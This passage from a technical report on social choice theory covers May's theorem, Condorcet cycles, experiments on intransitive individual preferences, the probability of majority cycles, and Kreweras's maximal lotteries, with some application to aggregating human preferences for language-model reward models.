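Arrow also observed that plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first places wins, and Borda's scores both meet May's conditions when there are more than two alternatives. He thought it would be hard to describe all the rules that do.

Gammie shows that if each ballot names only a favourite, pairwise majority voting picks the same winners as plurality voting. A ballot for A then ranks A above B and C and treats B and C as equal. Among the sixty voters, A beats B by 23 to 19 and C by 23 to 18, while B beats C by 19 to 18. The cycle disappears only because the ballots no longer show how voters rank the alternatives below their favourites.

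Horan and colleagues keep the full rankings and add a condition that links choices from larger and smaller sets. Their rules pick one or more alternatives from whatever set is available. Anonymity and neutrality have their usual meaning. The other two conditions are:

- Positive responsiveness: suppose the rule picks x, and one voter then raises x relative to y. The rule must still pick x, must not pick y, and must not pick anything that it did not pick before.
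- Nash independence: removing alternatives that the rule did not pick leaves its choice unchanged. The condition resembles one that John Nash used in 1950 in his theory of bargaining.

Their first theorem covers profiles in which nobody is indifferent and there is a Condorcet winner. On these profiles, the only rule that meets all four conditions is the one that picks the Condorcet winner alone. (For an even number of voters, positive responsiveness must also apply when several voters raise x at once, because a single change can turn a majority of two into a tie and so leave a profile with no Condorcet winner.)

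To see why, let c be the Condorcet winner and suppose the rule picks only some other alternative, x. If we remove everything except x and c, Nash independence requires the rule to pick x again. But a majority prefers c to x, so May's theorem requires it to pick c alone. The same contradiction arises if the rule picks both x and c. If it picks a larger set, we raise some of the chosen alternatives in individual voters' rankings without moving any of them past c. Each change forces the rule to drop other alternatives, until at most one besides c is left and the first argument applies.

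Borda's rule fails this test because it violates Nash independence. In Condorcet's example of Peter, Paul and Jack, it picks Paul when all three are candidates but Peter when Jack withdraws.

The four conditions cannot all hold on a set of profiles much larger than those with a Condorcet winner. Suppose there are at least three voters and three alternatives, and at least four of one or the other. Horan and colleagues prove that no rule then meets the four conditions on every profile of strict rankings that has a Condorcet winner or could gain one if a single voter raised one alternative. Their argument is easiest to follow with four voters who rank the alternatives ABC, BCA, CAB and ABC. A beats B and B beats C, each by 3 to 1, and A ties with C.

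First, the rule cannot pick a single alternative. If it picked only A, it would still have to pick only A after B withdrew, but A and C tie. By the same reasoning, it cannot pick only B, which loses to A, or only C, which loses to B.

The rule also cannot pick C together with others. If it did, and the first voter then moved C above both A and B to the top of her ranking, C would become the only choice. C would have to remain the only choice after A withdrew, but B and C would then be tied 2 to 2.

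This leaves only the option of picking A and B together. If C withdraws, the rule must still pick both, but A beats B by 3 to 1. So no choice is possible, even though this profile has no majority cycle and A is unbeaten.

A rule does exist for exactly three voters and three alternatives with no indifference. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and all three alternatives if there is a cycle. With the voters ABC, BCA and CAB, if one voter moves an alternative above the one that beats it, that alternative becomes the Condorcet winner, so the rule responds as it should. It doesn't with the sixty voters. If one of them moves A above C, C still beats A by 34 to 26, so the cycle remains and the rule still picks all three.

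### Majority voting compared with the Borda count

In *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) restrict the rankings that voters may hold and ask which voting rules then satisfy a set of conditions. They assume an electorate so large that ties almost never happen. The rule must satisfy the Pareto condition, anonymity and neutrality, and it must choose a single winner who would still win if losing candidates dropped out. It must also be strategy-proof, meaning that no group of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences.

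Majority voting, which elects the Condorcet winner, is the only rule that can meet all these conditions, whichever rankings are allowed. It meets them as long as the allowed rankings do not include a set like ABC, BCA and CAB, which could produce a cycle. In 2008 the same two economists had compared the rules without requiring strategy-proofness, but with the condition that only rankings count. They found that majority voting works for every set of allowed rankings for which any other rule works, and that for each other rule there is some set where majority voting works and that rule does not.

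The Borda count can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when no cycle is possible. Suppose 33 voters rank the alternatives ABC and 27 rank them BCA. These rankings are single-peaked with B in the middle, and A beats both B and C by 33 to 27. But B has a Borda score of 87, from 27 votes against A and 60 against C, while A has 66. The Borda count elects B, but A would win if C dropped out.

This is good evidence for majority voting when voters agree on a line or some similar structure. It doesn't settle what Condorcet's sixty voters should do, because their rankings include all three needed for a cycle. When voters misreport and create a cycle, Dasgupta and Maskin suggest choosing at random from the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every candidate outside it. For the sixty voters this set is A, B and C, and each would have an equal chance, whatever the margins between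 them.

### Strength of preference

One objection to May's theorem is that it ignores how much voters care. Suppose the 33 voters who prefer A to B hardly mind which they get, while the other 27 would be miserable with A. Majority voting still chooses A. Voters can't express this difference because they can only vote −1, 0 or 1. Anonymity and neutrality then prevent the rule from compensating by giving extra weight to particular voters or to B.

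One alternative is to let voters grade the candidates from 1 to 10 and add up the grades. If each of the 33 gives A an 8 and B a 7, and each of the 27 gives A a 1 and B a 10, B wins by 501 points to 291. But the 33 can get A elected by giving it a 10 and B a 1, which changes the totals to 357 for A and 303 for B. Every voter then gives only 1s and 10s, and the winner is the same as under majority voting.

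Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that a rule that always produces a clear winner and gives voters no reason to misreport must use only their rankings. They also recall Arrow's reply that we can find out which of two alternatives someone prefers by offering her the choice, but he saw no reliable way to find out how strongly she prefers it.

These replies are strong for an election, where voters care who wins. They show that reported strengths of preference are unreliable there, but not that strength is irrelevant to what the group should do. They apply less well to people with no stake in the result, such as Guilbaud's examiners, who add marks on a common scale.

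Borda's scores depend on how far apart two alternatives are in each ranking, which may make them look like a compromise. Among Condorcet's sixty voters, all 33 who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, while 17 of the 27 who prefer B put C in between. Borda counts those 17 preferences double, so B gains 44 points over A from the voters who prefer B and loses 33 from those who prefer A, which gives B its lead of 11. But a voter who ranks C between B and A may think all three nearly equal, and the extra weight disappears if C withdraws.

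### May's marriage experiment

May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that a single person can also have circular preferences, and used an experiment to question whether utility theory can describe how people choose. Economists represent someone's preferences by a utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever she prefers. Numbers are always ordered, so they cannot represent circular preferences. Testing whether someone's preferences are transitive therefore also tests whether she has a utility function.

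May asked 62 college students to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners. He showed them only two at a time, on separate occasions, and did not let them answer that they were indifferent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the descriptions:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
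| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

The order is ABC by intelligence, BCA by looks and CAB by wealth. The three criteria give the same rankings as the three voters in the simplest majority cycle.

Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, made circular choices, and all of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This pattern results from choosing whichever partner is better on two of the three criteria. May concluded that these students combined the criteria as a committee combines votes. Another 21 ranked the partners by intelligence and, like the 17, chose A over B and B over C. At least 38 of the 62 students therefore made those two choices, a clear majority on both pairs. Between A and C, the 21 chose A and the 17 chose C.

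By May's own theorem, a person must follow the majority of her criteria if she gives them equal weight, treats the options alike and lets any single criterion break a tie. But there is less reason to accept these conditions for criteria than for voters. Nobody is wronged if she cares more about intelligence than about wealth, and she can ask herself how much of one she would give up for the other. The 21 students who ranked by intelligence may have let that criterion override the others.

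Choosing whichever option is better on eleven of twelve equally important criteria can lead to a cycle when there are twelve options, just as a vote with a very high threshold can. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think counting criteria can still be tempting, because most of us would choose this way between two options that are hard to compare otherwise.

The usual objection to circular preferences is that a person who has them could lose money indefinitely. If she has B, she would pay a little to exchange it for A, then pay again to exchange A for C and C for B, ending up with what she had at the start. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people rarely call a group irrational for having a majority cycle, although the group could lose money in the same way. They also describe cases between the individual and the group. For example, someone who knows nothing about computers may follow the majority of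 several consumer guides and find that the majority recommendations form a circle.

### Circular preferences or inconsistent answers

The number of circular answers in May's experiment is weak evidence by itself. Two of the eight ways to answer the three questions are circular, so 62 students tossing a coin for each answer would produce about 15 or 16 circular patterns. The cycles' shared direction is better evidence, because with coin tosses about half of them would run the other way.

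But students could produce cycles in one direction without counting criteria. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, discuss a person who draws one of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each question. Each order is consistent, but she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³, or about 4 per cent. If all 62 students had judged each pair by one criterion picked at random, we would expect about 18 cycles in May's direction and 2 in the other, which is close to the 17 and none that he found.

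Asking the same questions twice helps to distinguish these explanations, since a student who counts criteria should give the same circular answers both times. Moscati describes a 1957 study in which the sociologist Arnold Rose did this. Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. He found 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 per cent of the first set did not recur. The rest involved crimes that the students had already judged to be nearly equal. Rose attributed the cycles to carelessness and to the lack of an "equal" option. Some economists also criticised May's experiment for lacking that option.

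Andreas Papandreou, an economist who later became prime minister of Greece, presented another test at the December 1952 meeting where May first reported his results. In his final study, 18 students chose among sets of four tickets for two kinds of entertainment, such as three basketball games and one concert. He defined preference by how often a student chose one option over another, and at least 704 of 810 cases were compatible with a form of transitivity based on these frequencies. However, his options were less likely than May's to produce cycles, because each group of three options ranged from mostly one kind of ticket to mostly the other and did not involve three criteria that could each rank the options differently.

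*Transitive Mate Preferences*, like May's experiment, studies choices between potential partners. Participants chose repeatedly, for both short and long relationships. Four models that assume transitive preferences explained their choices better than four that allow cycles. This is evidence against May's belief that such cycles are common, though it does not rule them out for options designed to conflict as sharply as his.

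Butler and Pogrebna built options of that kind from lotteries and tested them on students at the University of Warwick. In one set, X pays £15 with probability two thirds and £3 otherwise, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27 with probability one third and £5 otherwise. In each of two rounds, about 60 per cent of the students made circular choices among these three, most often preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Neither coin tosses nor random switching between consistent orders would produce so many. In the second round, 26 per cent of the students repeated their cycle from the first, whichever it was, compared with about 3 per cent expected from coin tosses. In most of the other ten sets, 10 to 30 per cent of the students made circular choices. In one of the ten, a control, 8 per cent did so in the first round and 4 per cent in the second.

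## How likely a cycle is: calculations from 1952 to the present

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that pairwise majorities can form any pattern. For any choice of a winner or a tie in each pair of alternatives, his proof shows how to build an electorate that produces those results, even though each member has a consistent ranking.

### Two voters for each pair

McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each pair that has a winner, as *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) notes. To make A beat B, the construction has one voter rank A first, B second and the other alternatives below them in any order. The second voter ranks those other alternatives in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both voters prefer A to B but disagree about every other pair, so together they add 2 to A's margin over B and change no other margin. Repeating this for each pair that has a winner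 produces the whole pattern.

For a cycle of three alternatives, the construction gives six voters:

| Result | One voter | Other voter |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | ABC | CAB |
| B beats C | BCA | ABC |
| C beats A | CAB | BCA |

These are the three voters of the simplest majority cycle, each counted twice, so every majority is 4 to 2. Four alternatives have six pairs, so twelve voters, two for each pair, are enough for A, B and C to form a cycle while D beats all three.

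This construction needs up to n(n − 1) voters for n alternatives. *What majority decisions are possible* credits Stearns with reducing the number to n in 1959, and Erdős and Moser with reducing it to the order of n/log n in 1964. No construction can do much better. A thousand alternatives form 499,500 pairs, so there are 2 to the power of 499,500 patterns without ties, while k voters have only (1000!)ᵏ profiles. Producing every pattern therefore takes at least 59 voters.

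A small committee can produce only some of the patterns. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026), three voters can produce every pattern without ties on up to seven alternatives, but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that the smallest such pattern five voters cannot produce has between 13 and 22 alternatives. Five voters also cannot produce a certain pattern on 23 alternatives, in which each alternative beats eleven others. An earlier team had run a solver on that pattern for six weeks without getting an answer.

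### Guilbaud's figure of 8.8 per cent

McGarvey's theorem shows that cycles are possible but not how often they occur. Calculating that requires an assumption about how voters' rankings are distributed. The usual one is impartial culture, under which each voter independently draws a ranking, with all rankings equally likely.

Guilbaud counted the cases for three voters and three alternatives in his 1952 article. Each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A only if one voter has the ranking ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. These rankings can be assigned to the three voters in 6 ways. Another 6 profiles, with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, give the opposite cycle. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6 per cent.

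Guilbaud found that the chance rises slightly with the number of voters:

| Voters | Chance of a cycle among three alternatives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 7.0% |
| 9 | 7.8% |
| 25 | 8.4% |
| Limit | 8.8% |

The exact limit is 1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3). To derive it, we can work out how often A is a Condorcet winner. With probability 2/3, a voter ranks A first or last, so she either prefers A to both B and C or prefers both to A. With probability 1/3, she ranks A in the middle and prefers it to only one of them. The correlation between her two preferences, A against B and A against C, is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

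In a large electorate, A's margins over B and C approximately follow a joint normal distribution with this same correlation. Both margins are positive, making A the Condorcet winner, with probability (1/π) arccos(1/√3), or about 30.4 per cent. B and C have the same chance of winning, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2 per cent of the time. Ties become negligible as the electorate grows, so the remaining 8.8 per cent of cases are cycles.

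The figure would be much higher if voters did not have consistent rankings. If each voter tossed a coin for every pair, the three majorities would be independent. Two of their eight possible combinations are cycles, so the probability of a cycle would be 25 per cent. Liu and colleagues criticise a 1973 calculation by Blin for allowing such inconsistent voters.

In small electorates, the probability of a Condorcet winner depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even. With two voters, a Condorcet winner must come first on both ballots, which happens only a third of the time. With three voters, there is a Condorcet winner 94.4 per cent of the time. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between odd and even electorates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters.

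### More alternatives and many voters

With more than three alternatives, a cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner, so the chance of a cycle and the chance of having no Condorcet winner are no longer the same.

For n alternatives and a very large electorate under impartial culture, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is

n × (1/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))ⁿ⁻¹ du,

where the integral runs over all real u, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Caizergues and colleagues attribute this form of the result to Robert May's 1971 paper. It gives the following values:

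| Alternatives | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% |
| 20 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 91.2% |

These figures are for a fixed number of alternatives and a growing electorate. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, lets both numbers grow. Under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner then tends to zero, even if the number of voters grows much faster than n⁴, where n is the number of alternatives.

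### Few voters and many alternatives

Small groups often choose from long lists. Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) gives the example of friends looking through many holiday rentals. People who compare a language model's responses are in a similar position, since the model can always generate more.

In 1968, Garman and Kamien calculated the chance of a Condorcet winner for small cases under impartial culture. They conjectured, as did DeMeyer and Plott, that for any fixed number of voters (at least three) this chance tends to zero as alternatives are added. Robert May proved the conjecture in 1971. He showed that for three voters and n alternatives the chance is close to 2.78/√n, which is about 9 per cent for a thousand alternatives. For more voters, he showed that it falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but the true rate remained unknown for fifty years.

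Sauermann found the rate for every odd number of voters. With 2k − 1 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner is approximately a constant that depends on k, divided by n^((k−1)/k), so it falls like 1/√n for three voters, 1/n^(2/3) for five and 1/n^(3/4) for seven. As the number of voters increases, the rate approaches 1/n.

A rough calculation shows where these rates come from. With 2k − 1 voters, A is a Condorcet winner if no rival is above it on k or more ballots. Suppose there are n alternatives and each voter puts a fraction q of them above A. Then about nqᵏ alternatives will be above A on every ballot in a given group of k voters. For A to have a reasonable chance of winning, this number can't be much more than 1, so q must be at most about n^(−1/k). The probability that A is this close to the top on all 2k − 1 ballots is about n^(−(2k−1)/k). Any of the n alternatives could be the winner,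 so we multiply by n, and the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is about n^(−(k−1)/k).

With three voters and a thousand alternatives, a Condorcet winner will usually be within roughly the top 32 on every ballot. An alternative that one voter loves and the other two rank in the middle will almost certainly lose to at least one other.

### Unequal weights

Impartial culture treats all alternatives as equally good. Liu and colleagues replace it with the Luce model, in which each alternative has a positive weight. A voter picks her first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks her second from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, she ranks A first with probability 3/6 and then B second with probability 2/3, so the ranking ABC has probability 1/3. When all the weights are equal, the model is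 the same as impartial culture.

They prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. The proof also covers even numbers of voters, for which the rate is 1/n. With four voters, as with three, two who prefer the same rival are enough to stop A from winning, but A now has to be near the top of four ballots instead of three.

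As the number of alternatives grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero if some voters have arbitrary rankings, provided that enough of the others follow the Luce model independently. In a group of seven, for example, up to two voters can have arbitrary rankings, even identical ones.

### The chance of at least one cycle

A cycle somewhere among the alternatives is much more likely than the lack of a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more voters and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Under impartial culture, the same constants work for any number of voters. In the Luce model, they depend on the number of voters and the bounds on the weights.

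For three voters under impartial culture, Guilbaud's count gives a bound of this kind. We divide the n alternatives into separate groups of three. Voters' rankings within one group are independent of their rankings within the others, and each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18. When n is a multiple of three, the chance that no group forms a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3). Thirty alternatives make ten groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43 per cent. The true chance is much higher, because thirty alternatives contain 4,060 triples, of which about 226 form cycles on average.

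With a thousand alternatives, the chance of having no cycle is below one in a hundred million, but the chance of having a Condorcet winner is still about 9 per cent. So almost every profile with a Condorcet winner also has a cycle.

The same argument works in the Luce model for any odd number of voters, because the groups are still independent and the limits on the weights keep each group's chance of a cycle above some fixed level. The one exception among even numbers is four voters, who can't produce a cycle of three alternatives without ties, so the argument needs groups of four alternatives in that case.

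### Cycles in a sample and in the population

A single reward perfectly represents the preferences of a population that follows the Luce model, although Liu and colleagues conclude that a single reward will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences. They reason that a reward cannot reproduce majorities that form a cycle.

In this model, a voter ranks alternative i above alternative j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the alternatives' weights. This probability is more than one half exactly when i has the larger weight, so a majority of the whole population prefers whichever alternative has the larger weight. Alternatives with equal weights tie, and there are no cycles. If each alternative's reward is the logarithm of its weight, the rewards predict both the winner of every pair and the share of the population that prefers it.

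The cycles in the theorem appear because a fixed number of voters is a small sample of this population, while the number of responses grows without limit. Suppose one response has weight 9 and all the others have weight 1, so 90 per cent of the population prefers it to any one rival. If we pick three voters, the chance that at least two of them prefer a particular rival is 2.8 per cent. With a thousand rivals, an average of 28 would beat the favourite, and the chance that the favourite beats them all is less than 7 per cent.

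With 101 voters, the chance that any of a million rivals wins a majority against the same response is less than one in a trillion. The theorem still applies, because a large enough set of responses would include one that beats the favourite, but the number needed would be astronomical.

If we instead keep the number of responses fixed and add voters, the sample's majorities come to match the population's order. The number of voters needed depends on how close the weights are. For ten responses whose weights double from each one to the next, 200 voters give the correct majority on all 45 pairs with probability above 99.9 per cent. If each weight is only 10 per cent larger than the one before, about 10,000 voters are enough for the same reliability. If two responses have exactly equal weights, chance decides the majority between them however many voters there are.

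Caizergues and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the Mallows model, where each voter's ranking is a random distortion of one reference order, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the top alternative in the reference order is the Condorcet winner tends to 1. They call this limit trivial and study how fast the probability approaches it. The limit fits Condorcet's view of voters as fallible observers of a true order, whose mistakes matter less as the number of voters grows.

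Liu and colleagues defend their choice of limit by noting that a developer has a finite number of annotators, while a model can generate unlimited responses. This is a good reason to expect cycles among the annotators' own preferences. If the annotators are the group whose majorities matter, the cycles are real and no reward can reproduce them. But if the annotators stand in for a wider public, such cycles are sampling error, which fitting a single reward could correct. The theorem therefore does not show that there are cycles in the public's preferences, which never contain them under the Luce model.

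In some populations, the majority preferences of the whole public form a cycle. If a third of the public holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Larger samples from such a population are more certain to show the cycle, whereas in the Luce model larger samples help to remove it. We can't determine from either model which kind of population we have.

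### Why people use an unrealistic assumption

Liu and colleagues call impartial culture "often unrealistic", though they use it for some of their results. Sauermann uses the example of the holiday rentals to explain one problem with it. Someone who likes beaches will tend to rank all the beach houses highly, so similar alternatives sit close together in her ranking. Some rentals are also simply better than others, and most people will prefer them. So friends usually agree on a rental, although the calculation suggests that they rarely should.

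Small departures from the assumption matter especially in large electorates, because the assumption makes the population tie exactly on every pair. Suppose that 51 per cent of the population prefers A to B, and 51 per cent prefers A to C. If 50,000 voters are drawn at random from this population, A is the Condorcet winner with a probability above 99.9 per cent. The limit of 8.8 per cent applies only when there is no such imbalance, so we can't treat it as an estimate of how often cycles occur in real elections.

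The result also depends on what counts as equally likely. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues drew divisions of the population among the six rankings at random, with every division equally likely, and about 6 per cent produced a cycle.

Guilbaud used his figure as a baseline, not a forecast. He compared the calculation to listing the faces of a die, and said that the recorded cycles in real assemblies were too isolated to show how common cycles are. If cycles appear much more often than one time in ten over a long run of votes on three alternatives, he argued, it is reasonable to look for a specific cause that sets the voters' opinions against one another. This use doesn't require impartial culture to be true. Impartial culture is also a convenient assumption to start from in mathematical work, because every alternative has the same chance of winning and one calculation covers them all.

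Sauermann proves that cycles can be more likely than they are under impartial culture. If three voters each draw one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, they form a cycle whenever all three draw different rankings. This happens in 6 of 27 cases, or 22 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent under impartial culture. The proof refutes a claim by William Gehrlein, who wrote a standard book on the subject, that cycles are most likely when preferences are balanced between every pair of candidates. It also refutes another defence of impartial culture, that it is the worst case and real electorates should therefore have a Condorcet winner at least as often.

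She shows that, for any number of alternatives, a Condorcet winner is least likely in this kind of population, where all voters share the same circular order but start at different places in it. With three voters, the chance is close to 3/n, far below 2.78/√n when there are many alternatives. Voters in such a population are far from evenly split on individual pairs. With a hundred alternatives, 99 per cent of them prefer each alternative to the next one in the circle.

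For three alternatives, the defence does hold if the population's own majorities, counting ties, are transitive. Tsetlin and colleagues proved that impartial culture gives the lowest chance of a Condorcet winner among all such populations, and they conjectured that the same is true for more than three alternatives.

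## A lottery in place of a winner: Kreweras's proposal, published in 1965

When there is no Condorcet winner, a group could draw the winner at random, with probabilities calculated from the votes. Later authors credit this idea to Germain Kreweras, a French mathematician and social scientist. The American mathematician Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984, and researchers have since trained language models on the game used to calculate the probabilities.

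Kreweras (1963), in *Les décisions collectives*, cites Condorcet's Essay, Arrow's book, Guilbaud's 1952 article, Black's 1948 paper and *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 game theory textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The article came out in the journal of Guilbaud's research centre. Marc Barbut had founded the journal in 1962, as Monjardet recounts. So Kreweras knew both the problem of cycles and the theory of games, but his references don't show that he had already combined them.

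Later authors cite a different text for the lottery itself, Kreweras's chapter "Aggregation of preference orderings". It appeared in 1965 in the proceedings of two seminars, held at Menthon-Saint-Bernard, France, in 1960 and at Gösing, Austria, in 1962. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, write that Kreweras was the first to conceive of such a lottery and that Fishburn proposed it independently. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, also credits both. This report relies on these two papers for the attribution to Kreweras. The derivation below follows the later theory, and his own steps may have been different.

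### A game with margins as payoffs

Two players each name an alternative at the same moment. The first player's payoff is the margin of her alternative over the second player's, and his payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. We can think of them as two parties that each choose a platform and care only about the size of their majority. Because the two payoffs always add up to zero, this is a zero-sum game. With Condorcet's sixty voters, the first player's payoffs are:

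| She names | He names A | He names B | He names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| B | −6 | 0 | 24 |
| C | 10 | −24 | 0 |

If she always names the same alternative, he can exploit it by answering A with C, B with A, or C with B. She does better to be unpredictable. A player with a pure strategy always names the same alternative, while a player with a mixed strategy gives each alternative a probability and draws one at random. In this game, a mixed strategy is a lottery over the alternatives.

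Let m(x, y) be the margin of x over y. If the first player uses the lottery p and the second uses q, and they draw independently, her expected payoff is

m(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) m(x, y),

where the sum runs over every choice of x and y. This is the expected number of voters who prefer the draw from p, minus the expected number who prefer the draw from q. For example, if she gives A and B a chance of one half each and he names C, her expected payoff is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 24 = 7.

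A lottery p is maximal if m(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q. To test whether p is maximal, we only need its expected margin against each single alternative, because m(p, q) is the average of those margins weighted by the probabilities in q.

### Why a maximal lottery always exists

The margin game is symmetric. Both players choose from the same alternatives, and if they swap choices, they also swap payoffs. So if both use the same lottery, each has an expected payoff of zero. Neither player can guarantee an expected payoff above zero, because the other might be using the same lottery.

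She can guarantee zero because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to every zero-sum game in which two players each have finitely many choices. Every such game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a mixed strategy that gives her at least v on average whatever the second player does, and he has one that holds her to at most v. In the margin game, v is zero because either player could bring the average to zero by copying the other's strategy. The strategy that guarantees her zero is a maximal lottery.

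For symmetric games, a short geometric argument also shows that a maximal lottery exists. A lottery's expected margins against the n alternatives are the coordinates of a point. The points for all the lotteries form a convex set, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If there were no maximal lottery, every point in the set would have at least one negative coordinate, so a flat surface could separate the set from the region where no coordinate is negative. The direction perpendicular to that surface would give a weight for each alternative. None of the weights would be negative, and the weighted average of every lottery's margins would be below zero. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights would form a lottery q to which every lottery loses. But then q would lose to itself, which is impossible because m(q, q) is zero.

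Allowing lotteries adds an option that nothing beats, but the cycle remains, since a lottery can still give A, B or C a probability of 1. Brandl uses this to answer the objection that someone with circular preferences would pay for one exchange after another. A person who can also choose lotteries can pick an unbeaten one and refuse all further exchanges. For a group, this protection lasts only until the draw. If the sixty voters draw A, 35 of them would rather have C, so they must agree beforehand to accept the result.

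### The formula for a cycle of three

Suppose A beats B by a votes, B beats C by b votes and C beats A by c votes. A lottery with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C) has these expected margins:

- against A: c × p(C) − a × p(B)
- against B: a × p(A) − b × p(C)
- against C: b × p(B) − c × p(A)

In a maximal lottery, none of the three margins can be negative, so every alternative must have a positive probability. If p(A) were zero, p(C) would also have to be zero to keep the margin against B from being negative, and p(B) would then have to be zero to keep the margin against A from being negative. The probabilities would not add up to 1. The same reasoning rules out a zero for B or C.

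The lottery's expected margin against itself is zero, and this is an average of the three margins above, with the three probabilities as weights. If none of the margins is negative and all the weights are positive, the average can be zero only if each margin is zero. So a × p(A) = b × p(C) and a × p(B) = c × p(C), which gives

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = b : c : a.

In a cycle of three alternatives, each one's probability is the margin between the other two, divided by the sum of all three margins. No other lottery satisfies the equations, so the cycle has exactly one maximal lottery.

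For the three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, every margin is 1 and the lottery gives each alternative a probability of one third. Their margin game is rock, paper, scissors, in which each object beats one of the others and loses to the third.

### The lottery for the sixty voters

Among Condorcet's sixty voters, the margins are 6 for A over B, 24 for B over C and 10 for C over A, which add up to 40. A's probability is therefore 24/40, or 60 per cent, B's is 10/40, or 25 per cent, and C's is 6/40, or 15 per cent. The group could draw one ball from an urn containing twelve for A, five for B and three for C.

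We can check the lottery against each alternative:

| Rival | When the draw is A | When the draw is B | When the draw is C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 × 6 = 3.6 | 0 | 0.15 × (−24) = −3.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 × (−10) = −6 | 0.25 × 24 = 6 | 0 | 0 |

These averages depend on how many voters are in each majority, so a large majority can balance a small one that occurs more often. Compared with choosing A, the lottery picks B, which a majority likes less, 25 per cent of the time, and C, which a majority likes more, only 15 per cent of the time. The two balance because C beats A by more votes than A beats B.

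The lottery gives A most of the probability, although B has the highest Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda score of a language model's response as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. For the sixty voters, with both rivals equally likely, this chance is 57.5 per cent for B, 48.3 per cent for A and 44.2 per cent for C. B leads because it beats C by a large margin, and a random rival is C half the time. In the margin game, an opponent who wants to win chooses the rival. If he expects B, he will name A, which beats B.

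B's large win over C helps A in the lottery. C is the only alternative that beats A, and B beats C so heavily that a small chance of B is enough to stop an opponent from gaining by naming C. B's chance would be higher if its win were smaller. If B beat C by only 12 votes, the probabilities would be about 43 per cent for A, 36 per cent for B and 21 per cent for C.

The lottery also differs from Condorcet's repair, which puts B first as the alternative most likely to be the best. If the aim is to choose the best alternative, giving B only a one-in-four chance makes a mistake more likely. The lottery makes more sense if the votes express preferences, with no true order behind them.

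### Sizes of majorities, or only who wins

In another version of the game, a player who names the winner of a pair gets 1 and the other gets −1, however large the majority is. Brandl and colleagues list Kreweras among the authors who considered this version. In their example, two voters rank the alternatives ABC, two rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1. With margins as payoffs, the lottery gives A a probability of three fifths and B and C one fifth each. With payoffs of 1 and −1, it gives each alternative one third.

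By this account, Kreweras would have given Condorcet's three alternatives equal chances, and the figures of 60, 25 and 15 per cent belong to a later form of his idea. Brandl credits Kreweras and Fishburn with the version that uses margins, but his paper with Brandt and Stricker is the better source on this point because it deals directly with the difference between the two versions.

The choice between the two versions depends on what the group wants to balance. If A, B and C have equal chances, then for any given alternative, a majority is as likely to prefer the one drawn as to prefer the given one. But the majorities differ in size. B's win over C is four times as large as its loss to A, so on average B has 6 more supporters than the alternative drawn. The version that counts only wins needs less information, because the group only has to know which alternative won each pair, but it ignores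 how many voters each result disappoints.

### When the lottery leaves nothing to chance

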